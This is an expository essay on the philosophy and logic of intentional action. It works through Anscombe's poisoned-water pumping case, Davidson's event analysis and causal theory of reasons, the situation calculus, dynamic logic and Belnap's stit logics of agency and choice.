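# Intentional action and commitment to a plan: formal accounts, and how they differ from accounts of action as something that merely occurs

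## What does it mean to do something on purpose?

An intentional action is something that an agent, a person or perhaps a machine, does on purpose. Sneezing and tripping over a kerb are not intentional actions. Philosophers since Aristotle have tried to explain the difference. Logicians and computer scientists took up the question later, because anyone who describes an agent's actions in symbols, or builds an agent that follows a plan, must decide how much of the difference to represent. Some theories leave it out and treat an action as a change that the agent brings about. Others include what the agent meant to do, or what it had decided to do before it started.

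Three cases show why the additions are tempting. In each, a man pumps water into the cistern of a house from a source that somebody has poisoned. The first man does not know about the poison. The second knows, but pumps only to earn his wage. The third pumps in order to poison the people in the house. A film of each case would show the same arm movements, the same flow of water and the same deaths. But the first man has done nothing worse on purpose than supply a house with water, while the third has poisoned the household on purpose. People disagree about whether the second man has too.

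The case is adapted from Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), a short book where much of the later debate starts. In her version, the house belongs to the chiefs of a murderous regime, and the man who poisoned the water source has told the pumper about the poison and about his hope that better people will take power. The passage, which God and the Good Life's *Anscombe's Intention* reprints for students, also describes the pumper's muscles contracting, his moving arm casting a shadow that looks like a face on a rockery, and the pump clicking out a rhythm. Which of these things is the man doing intentionally?

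Anscombe's test is to ask the person "Why are you doing that?", in the sense that calls for a reason and not merely a cause. The third man can give a reason for poisoning the household. The first can only reply that he wasn't aware he was doing so, and the question then doesn't apply to him. This reply isn't always acceptable. If a man with a saw in his hand claims not to know that he is sawing a plank, his listener will wonder what he means.

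The second man says that he didn't care about the poison and was only doing his job. Anscombe holds that this answer falls outside the range by which she defines intentional action, so on her account he pumps intentionally but does not poison intentionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) takes the opposite view of a nearly identical case. There, a man who keeps pumping for pay after he realises that the water is poisoned does poison the household intentionally, although he neither intends nor wants the harm. Part of the disagreement is about the word "intentionally". Both sides accept that the man knew about the poison, was not aiming at the deaths and intended to pump, but they differ over whether the word covers results that an agent merely expects. It seems safer to record these facts separately and to call the poisoning a side effect, meaning an outcome that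 he expects but does not aim at, either as an end or as a means. Calling it a side effect leaves open whether he is to blame.

### An arm goes up

The third man's pumping seems to contain something that the first man's lacks. In *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein (1953) asked more generally what is left over when we subtract the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that the person raises it. Something should be left over, because an arm can also go up in a spasm or when somebody else lifts the wrist, and in those cases the person is not acting (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science).

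Wittgenstein considers several candidates for the remainder in the surrounding remarks, and none of them works very well. It can't be the feeling of movement, because a laboratory subject with his eyes shut and an electric current running through him might have that feeling while his arm lies still. It can't be a wish, because people who raise an arm do not first wish that it would rise. Trying fails too, because people usually just raise an arm without trying to. And if the remainder were an inner act of willing, one could ask whether the person willed that act too, a question Wittgenstein thinks makes no sense.

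Many philosophers have nevertheless tried to answer the question. Early modern writers such as Descartes and Hobbes took desires or acts of will to be the cause of the movement, and Donald Davidson's causal theory, from the 1960s, gave that role to a belief and a desire. Others think the question itself is mistaken. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, they object to an "additive" conception of action, on which raising an arm consists of simpler parts that can be specified separately. Similarly, everything red is coloured, but nobody can say what remains of being red after taking away being coloured, and it would be odd to conclude that there must be a hidden residue.

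Anscombe has her own argument against the extra ingredient, which *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) reconstructs. Suppose some feature of the man, present while he moves, made his movement intentional. A movement is intentional only under some description, such as pumping or poisoning, so the feature would have to determine which one. But his muscles could be in exactly the same state if he were merely exercising or testing the handle, so that state would accompany poisoning a household only by accident. A feature connected to a description only by accident cannot make that description true.

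This argument works well if the extra feature is something in the muscles. Speaks doubts that it works against every candidate, and he seems right. Suppose the extra feature is an intention to greet somebody, and this intention causes a wave of the hand in the right way. The intention is already about greeting, so its link to the act of waving is not accidental. The argument therefore leaves room for theories that treat intentions as mental states with their own content.

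A more modest project, which does not need the full subtraction, is to take for granted that a woman is raising her arm and ask only what more it takes for her to raise it intentionally. This is enough for most formal work, because a logician typically starts with an agent and the actions available to it, rather than trying to build agency out of mere movements.

### Three uses of one word

People use "intention" in at least three ways. On Monday the third man has a future-directed intention to poison the household on Friday, which he may hold before taking any steps to carry it out. On Friday he is pumping intentionally, and the intention he has in pumping is his intention in action. He also pumps with the further intention of poisoning the household, just as the second man pumps with the further intention of getting paid.

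Anscombe found it implausible that the word "intention" is merely ambiguous, like "bank", and it is hard to disagree with her. If a man plans on Monday to do something on Friday, he surely does not need an unrelated kind of intention to carry it out when Friday comes. Besides, nearly everything people do takes time. Halfway through filling a cistern, a man intends the rest of the job in much the same way as he intended the whole of it the night before.

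So an account that fits one use has to be tested on the others, where simple accounts tend to fail. Defining intentional action as doing one thing for the sake of another fits the third man, but people also drum their fingers for no particular reason, and a chain of purposes has to stop somewhere. Nor does intentional action always carry out an intention formed beforehand, since people wave to a friend without any planning. Davidson at first held that "the intention with which" someone acts names nothing in the agent, and only redescribes the action in the light of the agent's reasons. But somebody can intend to review a book that she has not yet opened, and then there is no action to redescribe. Davidson came to accept this, and added that once such pure intentions exist, there is no reason to deny that the same kind of intention is present during the action as well.

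Most philosophers have followed him and treat intention as a state of mind from which the other uses derive. A minority, including Michael Thompson, start from action instead. They hold that to intend something is already to be on the way to doing it, which is why one can say today that Kieran "is visiting" the zoo next Thursday. This view has some appeal, but it is hard to reconcile with mistakes. If a woman intends to walk home by the shortest route and takes a wrong turn, she still has that intention but can no longer carry it out, so it is hard to see how she is on the way to doing it.

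A future-directed intention also has to be more than a belief about the future. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam" may be expressing a belief, supported by evidence such as having failed every other exam in the course, or an intention, supported by a reason failing appeals to him, such as wanting to annoy his parents. Likewise, the second and third men could both truly say that the people in the house are going to be poisoned, but the second would support this by pointing to the poison and the third by explaining what he hopes to achieve.

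### One action, several descriptions

Anscombe's work made it standard to say that actions are intentional "under a description". The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the phrase with Oedipus, who intentionally struck a man on the road and, with the same blow, unintentionally struck his father. In Davidson's example, someone comes home and flips a switch, which turns on the light, which alerts a burglar. Davidson counts this as one action with several true descriptions. It is intentional as flipping the switch and as turning on the light, but not as alerting the burglar, because the person doesn't know the burglar is there.

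Normally, if two names stand for the same thing, whatever is true of it under one name is true of it under the other. This inference fails for intentional action. From "she turned on the light intentionally" and "her turning on the light was her alerting the burglar" it does not follow that she alerted the burglar intentionally. A formal theory therefore has to attach intention to something finer than an event, such as a proposition or a type of action.

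Unlike Davidson, Hornsby, another philosopher of action, prefers to say that flipping the switch and turning on the light are different things the person did. The choice hardly matters here, because either way the person flipped the switch and turned on the light on purpose, and alerted the burglar by accident.

Asking "Why?" repeatedly also shows that the descriptions of an intentional action come in an order. The third man is moving his arm to pump water, pumping to fill the house's supply, and filling it to poison the inhabitants. Each answer gives the intention behind the action described in the previous one, and the philosopher Millgram compares the result to a set of nested Russian dolls. If the first two men are both there to earn a wage, they would give the same answer to each question. They differ from each other in what they know, while the third man differs from the second in his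 purpose.

Anscombe offers a way to check a person's purpose. A man who pumps in order to poison the household cannot keep claiming that purpose once he admits that pumping will not poison it. If he and a man who pumps for pay both learn that a filter in the pipe removes the poison, the would-be poisoner loses his reason for pumping, while the other man will carry on until he is paid.

### Four questions, and two tools for asking them

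The pump case combines three separate questions: what happened, what the agent brought about, and what the agent meant to do. The answers can differ. If somebody straps a man's wrist to a motor-driven handle, his arm goes up and down and the water flows, but he has not brought this about. The second man brings about a poisoning without meaning to. If the household moves out before anyone drinks, the third man has meant to poison them but has failed.

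A fourth question is what the agent was already committed to. Suppose one would-be poisoner made up his mind on Monday, turned down other work for Friday, and found out when the household would be at home. Another came to the pump for his wage, heard about the poison while he was there, and decided on the spot. From then on, both intend to poison the household. But on Tuesday the first man already had a decision to reason from, which ruled out some plans and called for others, and the second did not. Michael Bratman built his theory of intention around plans of this sort. Commitment also raises the question of when to give up a plan, since a man who learns on Wednesday that the house is empty has no reason to turn up on Friday.

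To address these questions, logicians use possible worlds, each of which is a complete way things could be. They model a person's beliefs as the set of worlds those beliefs leave open, and count the person as believing whatever is true in all of them. The water is clean in every world that the first man's beliefs leave open, and the actual world is not one of them. In every world that the other two men's beliefs leave open, if they pump, they send poison to the house.

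An agent's aims can also be represented by a set of worlds, those in which he gets what he is after. The household is poisoned in every world in the third man's set, whereas in every world in the second man's set he is paid, and in some of them nobody is harmed. But if a theory includes only worlds that the agent believes he could reach by pumping, the harmless worlds are excluded, and the second man seems to aim at the poisoning after all.

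The other tool is branching time, a model in which each moment has one past and several possible futures. In the drawing below, time runs from left to right and *m* is the moment when a man stands at the pump.

```
                               /--- they drink it ------ poisoned
             /--- he pumps ---<
            /                  \--- they move out ------ unharmed
past ----- m
            \
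             \--- he walks away ------------------------ unharmed
```

Each complete path, from the past through to the end of one branch, is a history, or a possible world spread out in time. The man rules out the bottom history by pumping at *m*, but which of the upper two comes about depends on the household. The drawing also illustrates a difficulty that Anscombe raises about her own example. If "poisoning the inhabitants" describes what the man is doing at the pump, when does he do it, given that nobody has drunk anything yet?

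The tree is the same whichever of the three men is at *m*. It shows what each man's choice rules out and what it leaves open, but not that the first man was ignorant or that the third intended murder.

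## How can a theory describe action without mentioning intention?

Most formal theories of action leave out intention, usually deliberately. Someone who wants to explain why one sentence about buttering toast follows from another, or to have a robot work out which steps lead to a charging point, can make considerable progress without asking what anyone intends. In *Action theories*, Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018) sort logics of action by how much detail they include. Some describe only a result, such as "the man brings it about that the cistern is full", while others also mention the means, such as "he fills the cistern by pumping". Theories that treat actions as events or changes of state can easily mention the means because they have a name for the event, whereas theories that treat an action as an outcome somebody brings about usually have no such name.

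### Buttering the toast

Suppose that Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom, with a knife, at midnight. It follows that he buttered the toast in the bathroom, that he buttered it with a knife, and that he buttered it. These inferences are obvious, but elementary logic has trouble explaining them. The usual translation treats "buttered" as a relation between Jones and the toast. Adding the bathroom turns it into a relation between three things, and the full sentence needs a relation between five. These are separate relations, with no more in common logically than buttering and admiring, so the form of the sentences doesn't explain why the long one implies the short ones.

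Davidson proposed that action sentences contain an unspoken reference to an event, and that adverbs describe this event. In the notation of MIT OpenCourseWare's *Problem Set 6*, an exercise for philosophy students, the sentence becomes:

```
∃x ( Buttering(Jones, the toast, x) & In(bathroom, x)
     & With(knife, x) & At(midnight, x) )
```

In English, there was an event *x* that was a buttering of the toast by Jones, and *x* was in the bathroom, with a knife, at midnight. The inferences are now trivial because we can drop any clause and the rest still follows, just as "she owns a big red car" implies "she owns a red car".

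A single "there was an event" governs the whole list, which prevents an invalid inference. If Jones buttered the toast in the bathroom with a spoon, and again in the kitchen with a knife, it doesn't follow that he buttered it in the bathroom with a knife. The formula doesn't imply that he did, because no single event was both in the bathroom and done with a knife.

The analysis also explains why we can replace one name for a thing with another. A pilot who flew to the Morning Star flew to the Evening Star, because both are Venus, even if she didn't know this and had orders to avoid the Evening Star. Likewise, the first man at the pump sent water to the house, and that water was the poisoned water, so he sent the poisoned water to the house, even though he didn't know it was poisoned.

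In Davidson's account, "intentionally" can't be one more clause in the formula that describes an event. He counts turning on the light and alerting the burglar as one event, so if the event itself were intentional, a person who intentionally turned on the light would also have intentionally alerted the burglar. He therefore keeps intention outside the event formula, in the phrase "it was intentional of Jones that *p*", where *p* is a sentence about what Jones did. On his view, "intentionally" doesn't describe the manner in which something is done, as "slowly" does.

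Davidson's answer to the question of what makes an event somebody's action is that some verbs imply an agent and others don't. "I insulted him" implies one and "I caught cold" does not, but we can't tell whether "I fell down" does until we learn whether I did it on purpose. He doubted that any grammatical test would sort the verbs. Most theorists now write the agent into the formula as a separate clause, Agent(*x*, Jones), which Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum (2023), in *Notes to Action*, describe as the prevailing version of his analysis. The clause identifies the agent but doesn't explain what makes someone an agent.

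### From one state to the next

Computer scientists had a different problem. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that decides what to do by proving that a strategy will achieve its goal. Their formalism, the situation calculus, treats an action as a step from one situation to another, where a situation is the complete state of the world at an instant. Result(*a*, *c*, *s*) stands for the situation that comes about when agent *a* performs action *c* in situation *s*. A rule for the pump might be:

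```
Poisoned(source, s)  →  Poisoned(cistern, Result(man, pump, s))
```

If the source is poisoned in *s*, pumping in *s* results in a situation where the cistern is poisoned. Nested Result expressions describe a strategy. For example, Result(man, pump, Result(man, walk to the pump, *s*)) is the situation after the man has walked to the pump and then pumped. A program can search through such expressions for a situation in which its goal holds.

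The rules have to cover what stays the same as well as what changes. The rule above does not imply that the house is still standing after the man has pumped, and a program must be able to prove this to plan the next step. McCarthy and Hayes named this the frame problem, and researchers spent decades on it. Result also yields exactly one next situation, which makes it hard to represent a case where the household may either drink the water or move out.

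Dynamic logic, which computer scientists developed for reasoning about programs, allows for several outcomes. It treats an action as a set of arrows between possible worlds, with an arrow from one world to another if performing the action in the first could lead to the second. There are two basic ways to talk about the arrows:

```
[a]p    after every possible way of carrying out a, p holds
⟨a⟩p    after at least one possible way of carrying out a, p holds
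```

In the pump example, [pump](the cistern contains poison) is true. If "pump" covers everything up to the evening, the household may have drunk the water by then or may have left. The household is therefore poisoned in some outcomes but not all, so ⟨pump⟩(the household is poisoned) is true and [pump](the household is poisoned) is false.

Dynamic logic also has ways to build long actions out of short ones. One can do *a* and then *b*, do either of them, repeat *a* any number of times, or test whether something is true and continue only if it is. Herzig and colleagues use these to describe felling a tree, as chopping for as long as the tree is not down. The same construction fills a cistern:

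```
( not full? ; pump )* ; full?
```

The man checks that the cistern isn't full, pumps one stroke, and repeats this until he finds it full. By logic alone, the cistern is full after every complete run, because a run ends only when he finds it full. However, this is also trivially true of a cistern with a hole in it, since no run is then complete. Programmers have to prove separately that a procedure will finish.

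Such a theory applies equally well to an electric motor with a float switch. In *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, Belnap (1991) notes that "action" in this tradition covers what programs and starter motors do, so he doubts that this notion has much special bearing on agency. The breadth is an advantage for planning and for checking procedures, because a plan that works for a person should also work for a machine that makes the same movements.

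### Bringing something about

The idea that acting means making something the case is older than either of these formalisms. Around 1100, Anselm of Canterbury wrote that whoever does something makes something be so or not be so. Legal theorists needed a similar idea for rights and duties, since one person may have a right that another *see to it* that a fence gets mended. But according to Belnap, nobody gave an explicit account of when such statements are true until Brian Chellas did in 1969.

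Davidson had objected that it was unclear what "brings it about that" applies to. If we could replace the sentence after it with any other true sentence, then a man who brought about one fact would have brought about every fact. Saying that he brings about "states of affairs" doesn't help without a theory of which sentences describe the same one. Possible worlds supply such a theory, in which the phrase applies to the set of worlds where the sentence is true. "The cistern is full" and "Caesar is dead" may both be true, but they are true in different sets of worlds, so they describe different states of affairs.

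"Brings it about" logic takes this route. In Dag Elgesem's version, which Herzig and colleagues present, every agent has a function. Given a world *w* and a goal, the function picks out the worlds in which the agent exercises the ability that he has in *w* to reach that goal. He can bring the goal about if there are any such worlds, and he does bring it about if *w* itself is one of them. A lion in a zoo can therefore have the ability to catch a zebra without ever catching one. Elgesem adds three conditions:

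- If somebody brings it about that *p*, then *p* is true.
- If he brings about *p* and also brings about *q*, he brings about "*p* and *q*".
- Nobody brings about a logical truth, such as that either it is raining or it isn't.

An odd consequence is that a person can bring about "*p* and *q*" without bringing about *q*. Suppose *q* is a logical truth. Then "*p* and *q*" is true in exactly the same worlds as *p*, so anyone who brings about *p* also brings about "*p* and *q*". But he does not bring about *q*, because the third condition rules out bringing about a logical truth.

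These rules seem reasonable, but the function doesn't explain much, because we can't tell which worlds it picks out unless we already know what it is to exercise an ability. Belnap similarly found earlier systems' diagrams of related worlds hard to interpret. The logics of "sees to it that", which he abbreviated to stit, are more informative because they define agency in terms of choice. In *Logic and Artificial Intelligence*, Pacuit (2011) says that an action in these logics restricts the set of possible future histories, whereas dynamic logic treats an action as a transition between states.

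The construction goes as follows.

1. Time is a branching tree of moments, as in the earlier drawing of the pump.
2. Many histories, or complete paths through the tree, can pass through the same moment *m*, and a sentence about the future may be true on one and false on another. So we ask whether a sentence is true at a moment *and* a history, written *m*/*h*.
3. At each moment, every agent has a choice, which is a partition of the histories through that moment. In other words, it sorts them into groups, or cells, so that every history is in exactly one cell. When the agent acts, he confines the future to one cell, but he doesn't control which history within the cell comes about.
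4. If two histories only separate later, they must be in the same cell now. Nobody can choose today between futures that divide tomorrow.

An agent with only one cell has no real choice. Belnap suggests that most of us may be in this position most of the time, and that we certainly are when asleep.

Write Choice(*a*, *m*, *h*) for the cell of agent *a*'s choice at *m* that contains *h*. The simplest operator, which logicians name after Chellas, has one condition:

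```
a sees to it that p, at m/h, if and only if

(1)  p is true at m/h′ for every history h′ in Choice(a, m, h)
```

Condition (1) captures the idea that the agent's choice guarantees *p*. By itself, it lets in far too much. Caesar is dead on every history through the moment at which the man starts pumping, so the man sees to it that Caesar is dead. Horty and Belnap (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, use a second condition to exclude such cases, as Franz von Kutschera had done before them:

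```
(2)  p is false at m/h″ for at least one history h″ through m
```

Together, (1) and (2) define deliberative stit. Lorini (2013), in *Temporal STIT logic and its application to normative reasoning*, writes the definition as [*i*]*p* ∧ ¬□*p*, where [*i*]*p* is condition (1) for agent *i* and □*p* means that *p* is true whatever anybody does. Despite its name, deliberative stit doesn't require deliberation. A man who raises his hand without thinking satisfies the definition as long as he had an alternative. In an older version, achievement stit, an agent sees to a present fact if an earlier choice of his guaranteed it and the fact could have failed to hold by now.

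Both versions attribute a result to a choice made at one moment, which is awkward for actions that take time. Belnap's example is a runner who finishes a mile in ten minutes. She could have dropped out at any point, so no single choice before the finishing line guarantees the result. He suggests that a chain of choices should be able to serve as a single choice. Thomas Müller later introduced a separate operator for actions still in progress.

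### Four histories at the pump

To keep the pump case simple, suppose that a man makes a single choice at *m*, to pump or to walk away. Pumping always gets the poisoned water to the house, and the cistern has some clean water in it beforehand. The household will either stay and drink, or move out. That gives four histories:

| History | The man | The household | The cistern | What becomes of the household |
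|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h*₁ | pumps | drinks | poisoned | poisoned |
| *h*₂ | pumps | moves out | poisoned | unharmed |
| *h*₃ | walks away | drinks | clean | unharmed |
| *h*₄ | walks away | moves out | clean | unharmed |

The man's two cells are {*h*₁, *h*₂} and {*h*₃, *h*₄}. Suppose that *h*₁ happens. He then sees to it that the cistern will contain poison, because it will on both histories in his cell, which satisfies condition (1), and it won't on *h*₃, which satisfies condition (2). But he does not see to it that the household will be poisoned, because the household escapes on *h*₂, which his choice leaves open.

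The man also doesn't see to it that the source is poisoned, since that was true before he arrived. This result counts in favour of stit, because pumping the water doesn't make him the one who poisoned the source, even though poisoned water from the source can't reach the cistern unless the source is poisoned. Belnap makes the same point about first aid: someone who bandages an injured man sees to it that the man is bandaged, but not that he is injured.

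The definition of stit refers to a moment, the histories through it, the cell and the outcome. None of these depends on what the man at the pump knows or wants, so if "sees to it that the cistern will contain poison" is true of one of the three men, it is true of all three. It is false of a man whose wrist somebody has strapped to a motor-driven handle, because he has only one cell. Stit therefore separates what a man does from what merely happens to his arm, but it does not distinguish a murderer from a man who has no idea what he is doing.

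Some other results are stranger. If the first man walks away because he is tired, he sees to it that the household will not be poisoned, although he has never heard of any poison. The household also sees to this if it moves out because the rent has gone up. The man who pumps sees to it that the house will have fresh water, that the water will be poisoned and that the pump will click, since all three are true on exactly the histories where he pumps. An operator defined only in terms of these histories could not single out one of the three results as what he intended.

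Stit ("seeing to it that") theorists acknowledge that their accounts largely leave out intention. Belnap says that his definition removes any trace of an intentional relation between agent and outcome, and leaves open whether the choice itself is in any way intentional. Belnap and Perloff's *In the realm of agents* lists having "minimized reference to intention" among the simplifications they had to make. Lorini describes killing somebody as seeing to it that he is dead, which covers both murders and accidental killings. Later logicians, including Jan Broersen, have added operators for intention to stit.

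We can also treat the household as an agent, with the cells {*h*₁, *h*₃} for drinking and {*h*₂, *h*₄} for moving out. Each of their cells overlaps with each of the man's. This illustrates independence of agents, which Belnap calls the "Something Happens" condition. It requires that if we pick one available cell for every agent, at least one history belongs to all of them. No agent can therefore remove another's options by a simultaneous choice. When the man pumps and the household drinks, only *h*₁ remains, so the man and the household *together* see to it that the household will be poisoned. This correctly describes what their choices jointly guarantee, but it would be a terrible way to assign blame.

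Independence implies that Ann cannot see to it that Ben sees to anything. Suppose her choice guaranteed that Ben sees to it that *p*. Every choice open to Ben is compatible with Ann's, so every one of them would have to guarantee *p*. Then *p* would be true whatever Ben did, and condition (2) would fail. Ann can't get around this by giving Ben an order beforehand, because if the order guaranteed that he would see to *p* at the next moment, he would have no alternative when that moment came.

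That fits one idea of free choice quite well, but it makes stit poorly suited to describing threats and commands. "Brings it about" logic has no such condition, and it allows one agent to make another do something.

### Not doing, and refraining

Belnap thinks event theorists have explained only half of what needs explaining. Davidson wanted to explain how the meaning of an action sentence depends on its parts. But an action sentence can itself be part of a longer one, such as "Jones refrained from buttering the toast" or "Mary demanded that Jones butter the toast". According to Belnap, treating actions as events doesn't help explain these longer sentences, partly because events, unlike sentences and propositions, have no negations.

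The trouble is that a negation can go in several places. Suppose that when the man walks away from the pump, a boy is standing nearby who may or may not play with the handle. Consider three claims about the man:

- He sees to it that the cistern will not contain poison.
- He does not see to it that the cistern will contain poison.
- He sees to it that he does not see to it that the cistern will contain poison.

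By walking away, he makes the second and third claims true but not the first, because the boy may pump. The third claim is Belnap's definition of refraining. A man asleep in the next village has no choice to make, so only the second claim is true of him. As Belnap puts it, you did not see to it that the moon hung high last night, but there was no way in which you saw to that failure either.

The example of the boy also shows that "could have done otherwise" can mean two things. By pumping, the man sees to it that the cistern will contain poison. He could have refrained, but he could not have guaranteed clean water. People who argue about free will often don't say which of these they mean.

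An event theorist has a good reply to the slogan about negation. Davidson's formula is about an event, but it is still a sentence, and sentences have negations. "Jones did not butter the toast" means that no event was a buttering of the toast by Jones. For refraining, the theorist can stretch Davidson's phrase for intention a little and write "it was intentional of Jones that he did not butter the toast". This arguably fits the ordinary meaning of "refrain" better than Belnap's definition does. If a man was free to shut a valve but forgot to, then according to the stit formula he refrained from shutting it, but nobody would normally say that he did.

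The forgetful man omitted to shut the valve, and omissions are hard for the event theorist. McGinn, in *The Logical Form of Omission Sentences*, points out that an omission sentence isn't simply the negation of an action sentence, since we don't omit everything we don't do. Davidson's analysis would require omissions to be events with properties, and McGinn argues that they are not. Most people alive at the time also didn't shut the valve, and intention can't be what sets the forgetful man apart from them. The stit formula at least identifies him as someone who had a choice about the valve.

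Belnap also points out that longer sentences can restrict what kind of sentence goes inside them, which the reply about negation doesn't address. "Jones, butter the toast!" is a sensible order, but "Jones, catch cold!" is not, unless it tells Jones to do something that would bring on a cold, such as standing in a draught. Since Davidson left agency to the meanings of individual verbs, he has no general account of this difference. Belnap's test is that a sentence ascribes an action to Jones if it is equivalent to "Jones sees to it that" followed by the same sentence.

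I think the event theorist's best answer is to combine her account with stit. We can put Davidson's formula inside stit, so that Jones sees to it that there is an event which is a buttering of the toast, with a knife, at midnight. Stit also needs the event analysis, because "Jones sees to it that the toast is buttered with a knife" contains the problem about adverbs that Davidson started from, which the logic of choice does not solve.

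### How much detail?

When the household drinks the water and dies, most people would say the man at the pump poisoned them, whatever he knew. In stit logic, he did not see to it that they died, because they might have moved out. Marek Sergot, a computer scientist, found the same problem when testing this kind of logic on small examples. In one, someone tilts a table, and a vase on it falls and breaks. But the vase might have stayed where it was or survived the fall, so by this logic the person who tilted the table did not bring about the breakage.

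Sergot considers two weaker definitions, and neither works. Under the first, a man brings about an outcome if it happens and would not have happened had he done anything else. A poisoner who could also have used a bucket then doesn't count as bringing about the household's deaths, because the household might have died that way too. The second requires only that the outcome *might* not have happened had he acted differently. By that definition, a man who pumps on a day when it happens to rain counts as bringing about the rain, since it might have stayed dry if he had walked away.

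The theory's verdicts also depend on how much detail the modeller includes. In the four histories, pumping always gets the water to the house. If we add a fifth, in which the man pumps and the pipe bursts, he no longer sees to it that the cistern will contain poison, even though nothing about him or the pump has changed.

In one of Sergot's examples, two people, here called Ann and Ben, are in a room whose doorway is too narrow for both to use at once. In a simple model, either Ann goes through, or Ben does, or neither does. If Ann goes, Ann and Ben both bring it about that Ben stays in the room. Ann even brings it about that Ben brings this about. The model breaks the independence condition because each of them can go through, but they can't both do so.

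The example changes if people can try and fail. If both try, sometimes Ann gets through and sometimes they both get stuck, but Ben never gets through ahead of her. Independence holds again, since any combination of trying and not trying is possible. But when both try and Ann gets through, only Ann brings it about that Ben stays in the room. Whether or not Ben tries, she no longer brings it about that *he* brings it about.

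Herzig and colleagues use a similar doorway example to argue that independence is plausible for choosing or trying but less so for acting. This seems right, and a modeller can often keep the independence condition by describing attempts rather than actions. Sergot isn't persuaded that the condition is worth this effort, because he has found no convincing argument for it in the literature.

How we model time has the same effect. Ann and Ben are now cyclists heading towards each other, and Ben has a reflex that makes him swerve left when Ann swerves left and right when she swerves right. If we model the encounter as a single step, Ann brings it about that Ben brings it about that he swerves left. If we model it as two steps, first Ann's swerve and then Ben's, Ben has no alternative when his turn comes, so he doesn't bring about his own swerve.

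Sergot sees no reason to think that there is a most detailed model that could settle such cases, because any step can be split into smaller steps. The modeller could instead include only the options and risks that the agent has in mind. A model of the man at the pump would then leave out the burst pipe if it never occurred to him that the pipe might burst. But then what he sees to would depend on what he believes, and the theory would no longer be about choices and outcomes alone.

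## What makes a movement an intentional action?

A theory that appeals to the agent's beliefs and desires must explain how they are connected to what he does. The third man at the pump wants the household dead and believes that pumping will kill them, but he could still be pumping for some other reason. Davidson holds that the desire and the belief must cause the movement, and many philosophers accept some version of this view. Anscombe and her followers appeal instead to the agent's own knowledge of what he is doing.

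### Reasons as causes

Davidson (2001), in *Essays on Actions and Events*, a collection of papers that begins in 1963, calls the desire and the belief together the agent's *primary reason*. A primary reason for doing *A*, under the description *d*, consists of two things:

- a pro attitude towards actions that have a certain property
- a belief that *A*, under the description *d*, has that property.

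A pro attitude is anything that inclines a person towards doing something, such as a desire, a sense of duty or a passing urge. The person need not think the action worthwhile. Davidson gives the example of a man who has a lifelong urge to drink a can of paint but doesn't believe it is worth doing, even when he gives in.

The description of an action matters because wanting to turn on the light explains why someone flipped the switch, but not why she alerted a burglar by doing so.

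Someone can have a primary reason and act accordingly without acting for that reason. Suppose the third man also earns a wage for pumping, and needs the money. He has two primary reasons, and either would make sense of what he does. He might be pumping to kill the household, and be willing to do it unpaid, or he might be pumping only for the money, though he would be glad to see them dead. His desires, beliefs and movements could be the same in both cases. Davidson argues that the difference lies in which reason caused him to pump. Without causation, we can say that he had a reason and that he pumped, but not that he pumped *because* he had it.

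When Davidson first argued this, many philosophers under Wittgenstein's influence thought that reasons could not be causes. A. I. Melden, for example, held that a driver's intention to signal explains why he raises his arm by giving a fuller description of what he is doing. Davidson agrees that the intention explains the action in this way. But a driver with every reason to signal might be raising his arm to wave to a friend, and the fuller description would then be false.

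Melden also objected that a cause must be logically distinct from its effect, but describing somebody as intentionally signalling already implies that he meant to signal. However, this is a connection between descriptions. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, a burn only counts as sunburn if the sun caused it, but the exposure to the sun and the burn are still separate.

Others objected that causes operate by laws, and that no strict law connects wanting something with doing it. Davidson replies with the example of a hurricane, reported on page 5 of Tuesday's *Times*, that causes a catastrophe, reported on page 13 of Wednesday's *Tribune*. The event reported on page 5 caused the event reported on page 13, but it would be silly to look for a law about events reported on page 5. If a law covers the case, it will describe the events in quite different terms. For actions, those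 terms may be neurological or physical.

These replies show that reasons could be causes. The argument that they must be causes depends on nobody having a better account of "because". Some philosophers say that a reason explains an action by giving its goal, and that this is not a causal explanation. To identify the reason, they can appeal to what the person would have done if the circumstances had been different. If Mary would have eaten her asparagus even if it had tasted bad, but not if it had been unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. This test fails when someone has another reason that would have led them to act anyway. The third man may be pumping out of hatred, even though he would have pumped for the wage if he'd had nothing against the household.

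*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* replies differently. It says Davidson needs to add that some reasons motivate people more strongly than others, which his opponents can also say. Perhaps they can, but it is hard to see what the strength of a motive would be if stronger motives did not have more effect on what people do.

Later causal theories usually put an intention between the reason and the movement. Somebody can want clean teeth for months, and know that this requires a trip to the dentist, without going. According to Bratman, this person lacks an intention to go. In what David Velleman called the "standard story" of action, a desire and a belief cause an intention, which then causes the body to move. *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* gives the general form of such theories as the claim that a person does something intentionally only if he intended to do it.

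### The climber and the pigs

Davidson realised that a desire and a belief could cause the movement they give a person reason to make, but in the wrong way for it to be intentional. In his best-known example, a climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his hold loosens, but he has not let go on purpose.

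Davidson takes another example from Daniel Bennett. A man shoots at somebody he wants to kill and misses by a mile, but the noise stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the victim to death. The gunman's attempt caused the death he wanted, but few people would say that he killed the victim intentionally.

Philosophers call both cases causal deviance, but the deviance occurs at different points. The climber doesn't act at all, whereas the gunman fires on purpose and the deviance occurs between the shot and the death. Either kind could happen at the pump. If the thought of murder made the man at the pump tremble so much that he shook the handle and sent a cupful of water to the house, he would be like the climber. If he pumped steadily into a blocked pipe, and the clicking attracted a neighbour who helped by carrying the household a bucket from the same source, he would be like the gunman.

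An intention can cause a movement without making it an intentional action. The Stanford Encyclopedia's *Intention* describes a man who intends to shake as a signal to his confederate. The intention makes him nervous, and he shakes because of his nerves, not intentionally.

One repair is to require that the intention be the *proximate* cause of the movement, with nothing in between. This is meant to exclude the case of the climber, whose nervousness comes between his desire and his failing grip. But signals in the nerves and muscles come between an intention and any movement, and often so do further intentions about how to carry out the first one. An intermediate cause is a problem only if it is of the wrong kind, and the requirement does not specify which kinds are wrong.

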